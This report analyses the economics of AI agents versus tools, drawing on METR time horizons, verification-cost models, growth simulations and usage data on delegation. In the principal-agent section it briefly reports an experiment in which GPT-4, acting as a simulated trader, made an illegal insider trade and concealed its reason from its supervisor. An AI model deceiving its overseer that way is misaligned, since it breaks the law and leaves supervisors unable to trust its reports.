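The failure rates above are invented, but researchers have measured how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The best-known measurements come from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need to complete it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

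METR fits a curve to each model's results with two parameters: h, the 50 per cent horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. The horizon for any other success rate p is then

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

In a March 2026 analysis of its methods, METR (2026) put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the highest-scoring model it had measured, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its figures imply an 80 per cent horizon of little more than one hour. Raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 per cent therefore cut the usable task length to about a tenth.

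Extending the curve gives a rough estimate for the travel example. If the 80 per cent horizon is a tenth of the 50 per cent horizon, a 15 per cent failure rate corresponds to tasks of about 40 minutes, and a 5 per cent rate to tasks of about five minutes. METR does not publish figures for such high success rates. It explains that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty tasks would heavily affect the result.

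The tenfold drop is uncertain. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve and lowers the 80 per cent horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50 per cent horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. Across the reasonable alternatives METR tried for recent models, the 50 per cent horizon fell by up to 35 per cent and the 80 per cent horizon rose by up to 100 per cent. Applying both changes in full would reduce the tenfold drop to between three- and fourfold. In January, METR (2026) had also measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

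The January release also estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days counting only from 2024. METR finds very similar trends at 50 and 80 per cent reliability. At those rates a tenfold increase takes 10 to 14 months, so a buyer who needs 80 per cent reliability is, in effect, about a year behind the headline figure. The figures in hours go out of date quickly. In May 2026 METR added an early version of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

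An agent's time horizon is the amount of human labour it can replace with a 50 per cent success rate, not the number of hours it can work alone, and agents usually finish much faster than people do (METR, 2026). The success rate varies widely between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A buyer who can identify the tasks an agent reliably completes faces a much lower failure rate than the average suggests. Identifying them is easier when work recurs, which is also where workflows are strongest.

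Ordinary office work may be harder for agents than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear tests of success. METR found that performance dropped substantially when it judged agents' work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. METR's stated task lengths are based on human experts who come to each task without background, so a company's own experienced staff might need less time.

### A falling cost to automate and a stubborn cost to verify

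About two thirds of the first agent's $44 pays for the manager's time spent checking or redoing trips. Cheaper computing can reduce the agent's fee but doesn't directly change the manager's wage. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a model of the whole economy on this difference.

They compare two costs for each task i. The cost to automate is

c_A(i) = H_i / [K_C × (A + K_IP)],

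where H_i is the task's complexity, K_C is computing power, A is public knowledge and K_IP is the private data of firms. The cost to verify is

c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S,

where w is an expert's wage, t(i) is how long it takes for the truth about the result to come out, and S is the experience that human experts have built up. The delay t(i) is milliseconds for a programming error that stops the code from running, and years for an investment in a start-up. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often tell how something will turn out without waiting.

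A firm automates task i when the cost of automating it, c_A(i), is below the wage. It can afford to verify the task when the cost of verification, c_H(i), is below its verification budget B, the most it will pay to be sure of the result. Catalini and colleagues call the share of tasks that pass both tests the "verifiable share". Their "measurability gap" is the share that pass the first test minus the share that pass the second.

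Catalini and colleagues' main result is that, as computing power grows without limit, the share of tasks worth automating approaches 100 per cent, while the share that people can verify stays limited by human experience. Suppose half of all tasks are affordable to verify, spread evenly from easy to hard. If firms can profitably automate 40 per cent of tasks, 20 per cent of all tasks are automated but not affordable to verify. If computing power then doubles and the automated share rises to 80 per cent, that 20 per cent becomes 40 per cent. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms to use agents for these unverifiable tasks anyway, since each firm keeps the savings and bears only part of the harm.

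They add that experience may shrink, because people become good at checking work partly by doing it, and automating routine work removes that training for future checkers. In the simplest version of the model, experience settles at S = (T_m + T_sim)/d, where T_m and T_sim are the time spent on routine work and simulated practice, and d is the rate at which experience fades. If routine work falls from 40 to 10 per cent of people's time while practice stays at 10 per cent, S falls by 60 per cent and each verification costs two and a half times as much.

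Catalini and colleagues' model is theoretical, and they do not estimate its quantities from data. The effect of lost experience also depends on wages. In an extension of the model where experts' pay rises faster than their skill, more experience raises the cost of verification instead of lowering it. The formula also understates the case for delegating work that someone can inspect at once. The office manager can compare the bookings with the request in 18 minutes, without waiting for the trip to take place. Catalini and colleagues recognise that some work is easy to verify, and give mathematical proofs as an example. Their result matters most for work like company strategy, where an agent can produce figures that look good for a quarter and nobody can tell for years whether it chose well.

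### Must people do the verifying?

The widening gap follows partly from how the model is set up, because computing power appears in the formula for automating but not in the one for verifying. It also follows partly from a definition. Once a machine can score a check, such as whether a program passes its tests, Catalini and colleagues reclassify it as execution. Human verification then includes only what machines cannot yet check, so automation cannot make it cheaper, because any check that is automated leaves the category.

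They do consider using AI systems to check other AI systems. The cost of verification then becomes the lower of the human cost and a machine cost that falls as computing grows, which would close the measured gap. They object that the checker and the agent may miss the same errors. In the travel example, 3 per cent of trips go wrong after the manager's check. An AI checker that independently caught four fifths of those would leave 0.6 per cent, fewer than the tool route lets through. A checker that had learned from the same data as the agent and made the same mistakes might catch none, and the manager might stop looking because the two systems had agreed. The model represents this with a large penalty for correlated errors, but the size of the penalty is an assumption. The actual overlap in errors has to be measured, and it probably depends on whether the checker is a fresh copy of the same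 model, a different developer's model or a database of hotel reservations.

Tests on agents so far suggest that machine checking helps but raises the cost. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) measured the cost of having a model check a coding agent at every step. The total cost was 3.0 to 3.9 times that of an unchecked agent when the agent's own model did the checking, and 2.1 to 2.3 times when a small local model did. If the agent's whole $15 fee grew in the same proportion, checking by its own model would add $30 to $44 a trip, more than the manager's $18.

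Checking selectively costs less, and it can pay for itself if it steers the agent away from wasted steps. At one low rate of checking, the agent's run had to become 22 per cent shorter to cover the cost of checking with the agent's own model, or 10 per cent shorter with a local model. The largest reductions in *SWE-VERIFIER* were 17 and 19 per cent, which could cover the cost of the local model but not that of the agent's own.

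Cheap checking still leaves errors. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), an agent reached a final accuracy of 62.7 per cent on a set of test tasks after one AI critic reviewed its work once. The work, review and corrections cost an average of $0.47, while eighteen minutes of a person's time cost nearly forty times as much. But more than a third of the tasks still failed, so such a system would need a further check wherever L is high.

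Counting all of these costs can change which system looks best. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, describes studies that include the dollar cost of a mistake in the decision, as L does in the travel example. It also reports that web agents with add-on skills and memory rarely beat a plain agent with the same computing budget. The premise that people must do all the verifying is therefore too strong for work with clear tests. It holds better where success is hard to define, because a checking system then needs an accurate account of what the client wanted, which may be what the agent got wrong.

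### When the agent's aims or information differ from the client's

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal delegates work to an agent whose aims or information differ from hers and whose actions she cannot fully observe. Human employees may avoid effort, so firms spend money on supervision and bonuses. Hadfield and Koh note that an AI agent need not dislike work, which removes one reason for monitoring. But a developer cannot write down everything it wants from a system, just as an employer cannot put every duty in a contract, so nobody can be certain what the trained system is pursuing.

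*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) shows that the problem can arise without ill intent. In one of its examples, a user knows what she wants but not which options exist. Her AI system has information about the options but relies on her description of what she wants. It scores each option by how well it fits that description, minus a penalty that its designer added to steer it away from certain results, and returns the option with the highest score. If she knows about the penalty, she has reason to exaggerate. The office manager might write that a colleague must not change planes, because she expects the system to favour cheap connections. This gets her what she wanted if there is a suitable direct flight, but makes the trip worse if the only direct flight leaves three days early.

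Developers often judge an AI adviser by how helpful its answers seem during the conversation, before anyone knows how things turned out. This can reward the adviser for stressing surprising facts over representative ones. Immorlica and colleagues also construct an example in which a rational user gains nothing from such an adviser, even though everything it tells her is true.

In their framework, the user can veto any action that matters. An agent that books and pays without approval removes that protection and leaves the user to find problems afterwards, when she may be relying on the agent's own account. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trader in a simulation, made an illegal insider trade and hid the real reason for it from its supervisor. A check on bookings should use the airline's and hotel's records, since the agent's own summary could repeat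 its mistakes or conceal them.

### Who pays when a delegated task goes wrong

The L in the comparison is only the loss that falls on the buyer, and contracts and law can change that loss. Craig Auge, a partner at the US law firm Vorys, argues that contracts for agents should resemble those for outsourced services more than software licences. In *Agentic AI*, he suggests sorting an agent's possible actions into those it may take alone, may only recommend, may take with a person's approval, and must never take. He also suggests warranties about results, such as the accuracy of invoices, and logs that let the customer reconstruct what went wrong.

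His sample indemnity makes the provider pay for unauthorised actions caused by its own breach of contract or by the failure of safeguards it controls. This would cover an agent that overspent because its spending limit failed. If the agent booked the wrong hotel within its limit, the kind of mistake in the travel example, the indemnity would not clearly apply, and the buyer would have to rely on a warranty about results.

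Suppose a mistake costs $5,000. The first agent's expected cost is then $194 a trip, against $142 for the tool. If the provider has to pay half of each loss, the agent's cost to the buyer drops to $119 and it looks like the better choice. But the provider now expects to pay $75 a trip, and will have to add about that much to its fee unless it can prevent mistakes or insure against them more cheaply than the buyer can. Providers may well be able to do both, since they see failures across many customers.

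Liability matters more when the loss falls on people outside the contract. Suppose $4,500 of the $5,000 loss falls on clients who flew in for a meeting that the colleague missed. The company counts only $500, so the agent seems to cost $59 a trip and the tool $97. It chooses the agent, although the total cost to everyone is $52 a trip higher than with the tool. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, a firm sets its verification budget, B, by weighing the cost of checking against the losses it must pay for. If the law makes it pay for none of them, its checking falls to the minimum. Stricter liability raises B, and more work becomes worth verifying.

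Demand for guaranteed outcomes may also favour large firms. Catalini and colleagues expect customers to pay mainly for a guaranteed outcome rather than for the agent itself, and a provider can offer that guarantee only if it can absorb rare but very large losses. They think the best human checkers may cluster in a few firms with enough capital to do this. High-assurance work would then go to an oligopoly, and the rest of the market would get agents without a guarantee.

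## How much output would an economy forgo by using AI only as a tool?

In the travel example, an agent could arrange a trip more cheaply than a tool. An economy that allowed AI only as a tool would forgo such savings in every kind of work, along with whatever people could have produced in the time agents would have freed. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), Tobias Sytsma estimated the total forgone output with a growth model he built at RAND, a US policy research organisation.

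Sytsma compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI systems work without supervision at least as well as people do, and their number can grow as fast as the supply of computing power allows. He treats the two as extremes rather than forecasts, and assumes that the agents are safe and that the economy adopts them without disruption.

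### Output with and without AI labour

A production function gives an economy's output from its inputs. Tool World's is

Y = K^α × (A × L_H)^(1−α),

where Y is output, K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, L_H is the number of human workers and A is the level of technology. Sytsma sets α at 0.35, so 1 per cent more capital raises output by about 0.35 per cent. Agent World's function adds AI labour to human labour:

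Y = K^α × [A × (L_H + ωL_AI)]^(1−α),

where L_AI is the number of AI agents and ω is the number of human workers whose output each one matches. In Tool World, L_AI is zero.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and 100 units of capital, and A is 1. Without AI labour, its output is 100. If it adds 50 agents that each do the work of two people, effective labour doubles to 200 and output rises to 100^0.35 × 200^0.65, or about 157. Output less than doubles because the same capital is spread over twice as much labour. If capital doubles too, output reaches 200. Agent World can buy more capital and more labour, while Tool World can buy more capital but gets more labour only as its population grows.

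The number of agents depends on computing:

L_AI = χ × K_C,

where K_C is the stock of computing hardware and χ is the number of agents that one unit of it can run. Each year the economy spends a fixed share of its output on hardware, whose price falls by 15 per cent a year until it reaches 1 per cent of its 2025 level. More output therefore buys more agents, who produce more output. After a certain year, χ also rises as hardware gets cheaper. Sytsma calls this self-replication, though his explanation is that firms deploy more agents when agents are cheap to run.

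AI also affects research, which raises A. In simplified form,

new ideas per year = λ × R × D(A),

where R is research effort and λ is set so that technology grows by 0.9 per cent in 2025. D(A) falls as knowledge accumulates, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make. In Tool World, R is the number of human researchers multiplied by 1 + ψ_tool, the boost they get from AI tools. In Agent World, R is the number of human researchers plus ψ_agent times the number of AI researchers.

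| What Sytsma varies | Range |
|---|---|
| Human workers matched by one agent in production (ω) | 1 to 10 |
| Agents per unit of computing (χ) | 0.00001 to 0.01 |
| Share of GDP spent on computing hardware | 0.3% to 10% |
| Boost to a human researcher from tools (ψ_tool) | 10% to 90% |
| Human researchers matched by one AI researcher (ψ_agent) | 1 to 20 |
| First year of self-replication | 2026 to 2030 |
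| Response of χ to cheaper hardware | 0.1 to 1.0 |

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different combinations of these values. He labels ω, χ and ψ_agent "highly speculative" and the two self-replication ranges "pure speculation".

### What the simulations found

Tool World's GDP grew by an average of 2.0 per cent a year, only slightly more than the 1.8 per cent in a version of the model without AI. Agent World's grew by 5.8 per cent on average and 4.6 per cent at the median. Agent World's annual growth exceeded Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points, with a median of 2.6.

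By 2045, Agent World's GDP was on average 3.55 times Tool World's. Sytsma rounds this to 3.6 but elsewhere writes "three times" and "nearly four times". More importantly, a few runs with explosive growth pull the average above the typical result. After twenty years of growth at each world's median rate, Agent World would be only about 1.65 times as large as Tool World. Even at the average rates, it would be only about 2.1 times as large.

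Tool World came out ahead in about 2 per cent of runs, by an average of 0.1 percentage points a year. Agents in these runs were few and inefficient. The research equation may also contribute, because as written it gives human researchers in Agent World no boost from tools.

Agent World's lead over Tool World was largest where AI did nearly all the research. If AI made up less than a quarter of researchers, Agent World grew only slightly faster. If it made up at least 90 per cent, Sytsma puts the lead in 2045 at more than 15, at least 25 and more than 30 percentage points in different places. He suggests that partial adoption may therefore capture only a fraction of the benefits.

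The AI share of researchers in each simulation results from the other values, such as how many agents a unit of computing can run. Running more agents per unit raises both that share and the growth rate. The simulations do not show what would happen if an economy that could run many agents per unit reserved half its research jobs for people.

It is also unclear how much of the lead comes from research. Sytsma reports that productivity growth in the runs with at least 90 per cent AI researchers ends at 1.4 times its initial rate, or about 1.3 per cent a year. That could explain only a small part of a 15-point lead, so most of the lead would have to come from agents doing production work. But he also reports that the level of technology roughly quadruples by 2045, which would take average growth of about 7 per cent a year and is hard to reconcile with the 1.3 per cent figure.

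Sytsma then calculates how large the other benefits of staying with tools, such as safety or stability, would have to be to make up for the lost output. With future output discounted at 8 per cent a year, these benefits would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP. The lower figure applies to a very risk-averse planner, who gives most weight to the poorest outcomes, where agents add little. Agents never cause harm in the model, so the only risk this planner faces is that they add less output than hoped. Sytsma considers 1.2 times GDP a low threshold if staying with tools would prevent a catastrophe. If the growth gap continues after 2045, the range rises to 2.4 to 7.7 times GDP.

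### How much of the gap is built in?

Sytsma says Agent World's lead is unsurprising because he defined Tool World as an economy held back by its human population. He widens the gap further by assuming that tools raise output only by helping researchers find new ideas. In his model, a tool that lets an accountant finish twice as many tax returns adds nothing directly to GDP.

Sytsma cites estimates that AI tools raise productivity by 14 to 60 per cent in a range of occupations, but he applies them only to researchers. If all 100 workers in the earlier example became that much more productive, output would rise from 100 to between 109 and 136, even without more capital. In his simulations, Tool World's GDP in 2045 is on average only 3 per cent higher than it would be without AI. Modelling tools better would probably narrow the gap, but the economy would still depend on population.

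Sytsma also assumes that agents can perfectly substitute for people in all work, so an economy with enough of them never runs short of any particular kind. He acknowledges that Agent World would probably grow much more slowly if people and AI complemented each other, as some studies of current systems suggest they do. He treats each agent as including any robotic hardware it needs, yet the number of agents depends only on computing, so in his model adding chips increases the supply of electrical work as easily as the supply of programming.

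### When some tasks still need people

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) model an economy in which a shortage of one kind of work can limit total output. A machine can fully replace a person at a given task, but the tasks complement one another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, total output stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks.

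Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Tasks that machines do without limit | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work, if one third of GDP | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.38 |
| Half of GDP | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
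| 95% of GDP | 2.11 | 3.61 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti mainly use a σ of 0.3, at which unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by 18 per cent by their figures and 19 per cent by the formula. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports on a later article by Jones, in which replacing all cognitive labour, which it counts as half of all inputs, raises GDP by 19 per cent. This matches the formula at σ = 0.2. At σ = 0.3, even unlimited output from 95 per cent of the economy multiplies GDP by only 3.6, about the same as Agent World's average lead over Tool World in 2045. The formula leaves out any later growth in capital, which Sytsma includes.

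These results are very sensitive to σ. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that complementarity would block massive gains only if ρ, which equals (σ − 1)/σ, were below about −2. This corresponds to a σ below about one third, as both 0.2 and 0.3 are, and they think such values are probably outside the plausible range. *GATE* (2025), another model of AI and growth, also uses a single fixed value for ρ, but according to its documentation, the real relationship between human and AI labour is probably more varied and will change over time.

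Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over more tasks, including research. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent above its previous trend. For about 75 years, the simulated results are almost the same whether people keep 3 per cent of tasks for ever or machines eventually take over all of them.

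In their fast case, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. These figures are preliminary, and the slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) show growth reaching 13 per cent in the fast case. Either figure is well above Agent World's 20-year average of 5.8 per cent. The gain from AI could therefore be large despite human bottlenecks, because machines may remove those bottlenecks quickly.

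Bayesian Investor makes this objection to Jones and Tonetti in a personal blog post, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), and expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030. After that, the remaining bottlenecks would mostly involve things like energy rather than human labour. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes the opposite possibility. If even one essential physical task cannot be automated, human labour remains necessary however much computing the economy has.

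AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* reports economists' estimates of AI's effect that range from Daron Acemoglu's 0.71 per cent rise in US productivity over ten years to Anton Korinek's scenarios in which GDP grows by 18 per cent a year. The survey in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) attributes such differences partly to assumptions about which tasks AI can do and how strongly tasks complement one another. Sytsma's figure of 3.8 points also depends on the assumption that agents can do every task.

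### The value of automation and the value of agency

Sytsma presents his results as evidence in the debate over tools and agents, to which Gwern contributed. But the gap between Tool World and Agent World measures only the value of automation, meaning what an economy gains when AI does whole tasks in place of people. Sytsma's equations don't include goals, so the gap doesn't measure the value of agency, which is the further gain from having AI choose which tasks to do. For example, a service that compares four quotes from removal companies would count as AI labour, and so would a fixed workflow that books the vans. Both do work that a person would otherwise do, though neither chooses what to do next.

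Automation can be very valuable without agency. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, US private business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its productivity growth between then and 2023. Combine harvesters and welding robots took over whole tasks without pursuing goals of their own. The estimate is uncertain, partly because they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the minimum loss falls to 57 per cent.

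Economic models of much more capable AI do not require AI to be an agent either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines transformative AI as a "suite of AI algorithms" that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people. In that account, growth takes off because an economy can add computing and robots much faster than it can add people. Drexler's comprehensive services would fit this definition.

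Agency could still matter if directing AI takes up people's time. As Jones notes, computers can invert matrices quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Suppose the economy with 100 people and 100 units of capital uses AI workers that can each do the work of one person, and anyone not directing AI does ordinary work. To use invented ratios, one person can direct ten AI workers if they are services that need a new request for each task, or 1,000 if they are agents with bounded goals. General agents need no direction.

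| AI workers | Output with services | Output with bounded agents | Output with general agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 152 | 157 | 157 |
| 1,000 | 447 | 475 | 475 |
| 10,000 | 447 | 2,007 | 2,008 |

With 100 AI workers, services provide about nine tenths of the gain that agents do. With 10,000, agents produce more than four times as much as services, because all 100 people are directing services and can use at most 1,000 of them. The output of an economy that relied on such services would again depend on its human population, as in Tool World, though it would be much higher.

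Bounded agents almost entirely remove this limit. In the example, general agents have a substantial advantage only when there are more than 100,000 AI workers, because there are then too few people to direct bounded agents as well. Fixed workflows could raise the limits further, since a designer can decide the steps once for thousands of jobs. General agents would add much more output only if setting goals became the limit on output, or if they chose better goals than people did.

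## What are buyers choosing now?

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents there were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, so staff now spend time building monitoring tools and overseeing the agents' work. People's time to direct AI, which limited output in the invented economy of 100 people, is already scarce at Anthropic.

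Anthropic makes the agents it uses, so it is not a typical buyer. In August, *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. According to Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 57 per cent of organisations use agents for multi-stage work, but only 16 per cent use them for processes that span teams or run from end to end.

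Large firms are clearly buying what they call agents, though some may be counting fixed workflows. Better evidence comes from which tasks people delegate and how long they let the system work unsupervised.

### How often people hand over a whole task

Anthropic publishes detailed usage data in a series called the Economic Index. It counts a conversation as automated if the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no further input, and as augmentation if the two work on it together. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77 per cent of business uses through its API were automated, compared with about half of uses on Claude.ai, its chat product. (An API lets a customer's own software call the model directly.)

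The collaborative share of chat conversations has since risen slightly, from 52 per cent in November 2025 to 53 per cent in February 2026, according to PPC Land. The trend among API customers is harder to read. Netpeak's *Влияние ИИ на бизнес*, a marketing agency's summary of the November data, puts the automated share of API use at 75 per cent. PPC Land writes that this share fell sharply by February, but attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. Anthropic (2026) describes only a slight rise in collaborative API use over the same months, so businesses may not have delegated any less.

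Neither figure measures demand for agents. A request like "Translate this document" counts as automated, but a system that translates a document and stops is a service rather than an agent. Netpeak's examples of automated API work include sorting email by topic, drafting replies, processing invoices and booking meetings, which a company can run as services or as steps in a fixed workflow. The high API share shows that businesses want AI to complete whole tasks, as both Drexler and Gwern expected, but not that they want AI to decide what to do next.

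In June, Anthropic (2026) published a measure closer to agency. A classifier rated how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Anthropic compared Claude Code, its coding agent, with chat and Cowork, its product for longer office tasks. The ratings were 0.37 points higher on average in Claude Code, and higher for 26 of 31 types of output. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task, and the rest from their using Claude Code for different ones.

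Blog posts show the difference most clearly. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Claude Code users also choose the most capable models more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only conversations that used its Sonnet model. Anthropic suggests that the product probably matters more than the model, but people who already want to hand over a whole job may also be choosing Claude Code for it. The comparison probably understates the difference between chatting and delegating, because it groups Cowork with chat even though people also use Cowork for long delegated tasks.

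In chat and Cowork, people stay more involved in better-paid work, even though Claude also writes more per turn. Anthropic matched work conversations to occupations and compared the best-paid third with the worst-paid third. In the best-paid group, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn, and users took 1.53 times as many turns.

Figures OpenAI published in September 2025 suggest that most consumers were not delegating work. *Augment or Automate?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a US think tank, reports that more than 70 per cent of ChatGPT conversations were personal. The most common uses were practical guidance, finding information and writing. AEI contrasts this with Claude, saying that more than three quarters of its use was automated, but that share applied only to business use of the API. The ChatGPT figures are also more than a year old, and consumer agents have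 improved since.

### How long agents run before a person steps in

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents about how their systems work, kept the 86 systems in production or pilot use, and interviewed 20 development teams. Of the 60 systems with relevant data, 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent for fewer than five.

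Sixteen of the 20 teams had also set the sequence of tasks in advance. One system, which helps clinicians get approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent decides how to do each task but can't change the order or the objective. By the definitions used earlier, this is a fixed workflow with small agents inside it. The teams told Pan and colleagues that they had limited autonomy because they could not otherwise make their systems reliable enough.

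Only one team let its agent explore without constraints. The agent worked on infrastructure maintenance in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage, and the team checked its changes rigorously. It had a lot of autonomy within a limited job, so even the most autonomous of the 20 systems was not a general agent.

Among surveyed practitioners who had compared their agents with alternatives, 83 per cent preferred the agent to ordinary software or human work. But all of their agents had reached at least a pilot, so the figure would leave out buyers who tried an agent and gave up. The survey also drew disproportionately from the researchers' own networks.

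The study's data are also getting old. They cover April to November 2025, when the best models in use included Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and the time horizons METR measures have since grown several times over. Steps also vary in size, from a single database search to the writing of an entire program, so agents could take on much larger jobs without running for more steps.

People were still intervening in agents' work in the autumn of 2026, and both *Atria Dawn* and a case study from Zafin, a maker of banking software, recorded how often. The case study, *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), describes how Zafin's staff used the company's own agent system to change its software. They intervened 2.9 times per request on average, with a median of two. The median request took five cycles of work by the system and people together. Requests for one product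 took more cycles than requests for the other (9.4 against 6.7) but slightly fewer interventions (2.6 against 3), so the system must have completed more of the cycles without help.

For *Atria Dawn* (2026), people who had worked with agents recalled the most serious difficulty in each task. A person got the work moving again after 76 per cent of these 588 difficulties, and the agent recovered by itself after 23 per cent. People mostly helped by adding context, clarifying what they wanted, diagnosing the problem or suggesting another method. They edited part of the work in only 3.2 per cent of cases and took it over in 0.7 per cent. *Atria Dawn* also cites OpenAI's finding that more than half of successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

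These users had delegated the work but kept part of the thinking. That fits *The Novelty Bottleneck*, in which a person has to supply whatever the agent cannot infer, and it suggests that users often keep briefing the agent while it works. The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of how much people delegate, since someone who answers two questions during a six-hour job has still handed over nearly all of it.

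Corrections also let people use AI for longer tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports Claude's success rates in November 2025, which Claude itself judged from transcripts. Through the API, Claude succeeded on about 60 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45 per cent of those over five hours. Its success rate fell to 50 per cent at an estimated 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, Anthropic estimated that the rate would fall to 50 per cent only at around 19 hours. Anthropic attributes the difference to users correcting Claude as they go, although chat users may also bring easier tasks or give up on hard ones sooner.

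### Which work has gone to agents?

Software development has moved furthest towards agents. The Decoder reports that coding was still the largest use of Claude.ai in February, at 35 per cent, but was increasingly moving to the API, where Claude Code made up a growing share. One reason, according to Pan and colleagues, is that a team can compile and test a program within minutes, while an AI agent's mistake in insurance may show up only as a lost payment or a delay for a patient.

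Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published on 23 November, draws on 66 interviews its economists carried out at 58 US companies that use Claude. The Hungarian news site Qubit reports in *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) that nine companies had cut contractors, including developers, customer support staff, lawyers and administrative workers. One financial company had let go well over a hundred data processors and developers abroad.

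The companies had mostly outsourced this work already. A firm that sends contract reviews to a contractor has to describe what it wants and find some way to check the results. It can then give the same description to an AI system and use the same check. The firm has therefore already done two of the main tasks in delegating to an agent, which may explain why contractors have lost work sooner than employees.

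Agents can also write software that replaces them. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* reports that interviewees described 100 internal tools they had built with AI. Of these, 80 automated manual tasks and 20 replaced purchased software. A company may need a coding agent for only an afternoon to write a program that then runs repeatedly for months, and parts of that program may not call a model.

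Better models can also make a workflow obsolete. Qubit reports that interviewees told Anthropic that newer models had, within a few months, overtaken much of the AI software they had bought. In the travel example, a workflow that cost $6,000 to set up needed 150 trips to beat an agent on cost. If the workflow lasts only three months, it must handle all 150 trips in that time.

| Kind of work | What buyers mostly use now | Likely reason |
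|---|---|---|
| Writing and testing software, building websites and internal tools | Agents, with people reviewing the result | Tests find many mistakes quickly |
| Sorting email, processing invoices, preparing insurance approvals | Fixed workflows, sometimes with an agent inside a step | The same job recurs in the same form |
| Translation, calculation, short factual answers | Single services | One request is enough to specify the result |
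| Learning, personal advice, much well-paid professional work | Tools, in conversation | The user supplies context and judgement along the way |
| Moving customers' money | People or ordinary software; outside AI may at most read the account | Mistakes are costly and banks refuse access |

The boundaries are not sharp. One dental office in the interviews uses an agent to answer late-night calls, while others presumably still use voicemail. Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues at Microsoft Research argue in *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) that buyers remain at the tool stage for most office work, where help with single tasks still dominates. They say coding is among the first areas where people have begun to redesign the whole process around agents. Their essay is considered opinion and contains no usage data of its own.

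### Where the gains stop

Firms that expand their use of agents do not necessarily earn more. In McKinsey's survey, the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent while the use of agents spread. The effect may have grown at firms that already reported one, but the survey question would not show this because it does not distinguish small gains from large ones.

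Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). One possible explanation is that writing code is only part of the work behind a release. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would give a 30 per cent rise in releases if coding had originally taken about 36 per cent of the total time, with the rest spent deciding what to build, reviewing it and getting it approved. But coding activity can also rise because developers make more small changes or start projects that they never finish.

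Buyers who measure an agent by the code it writes will therefore overestimate what it adds. The missing downloads matter most here, because additional software releases benefit customers only if people use them.

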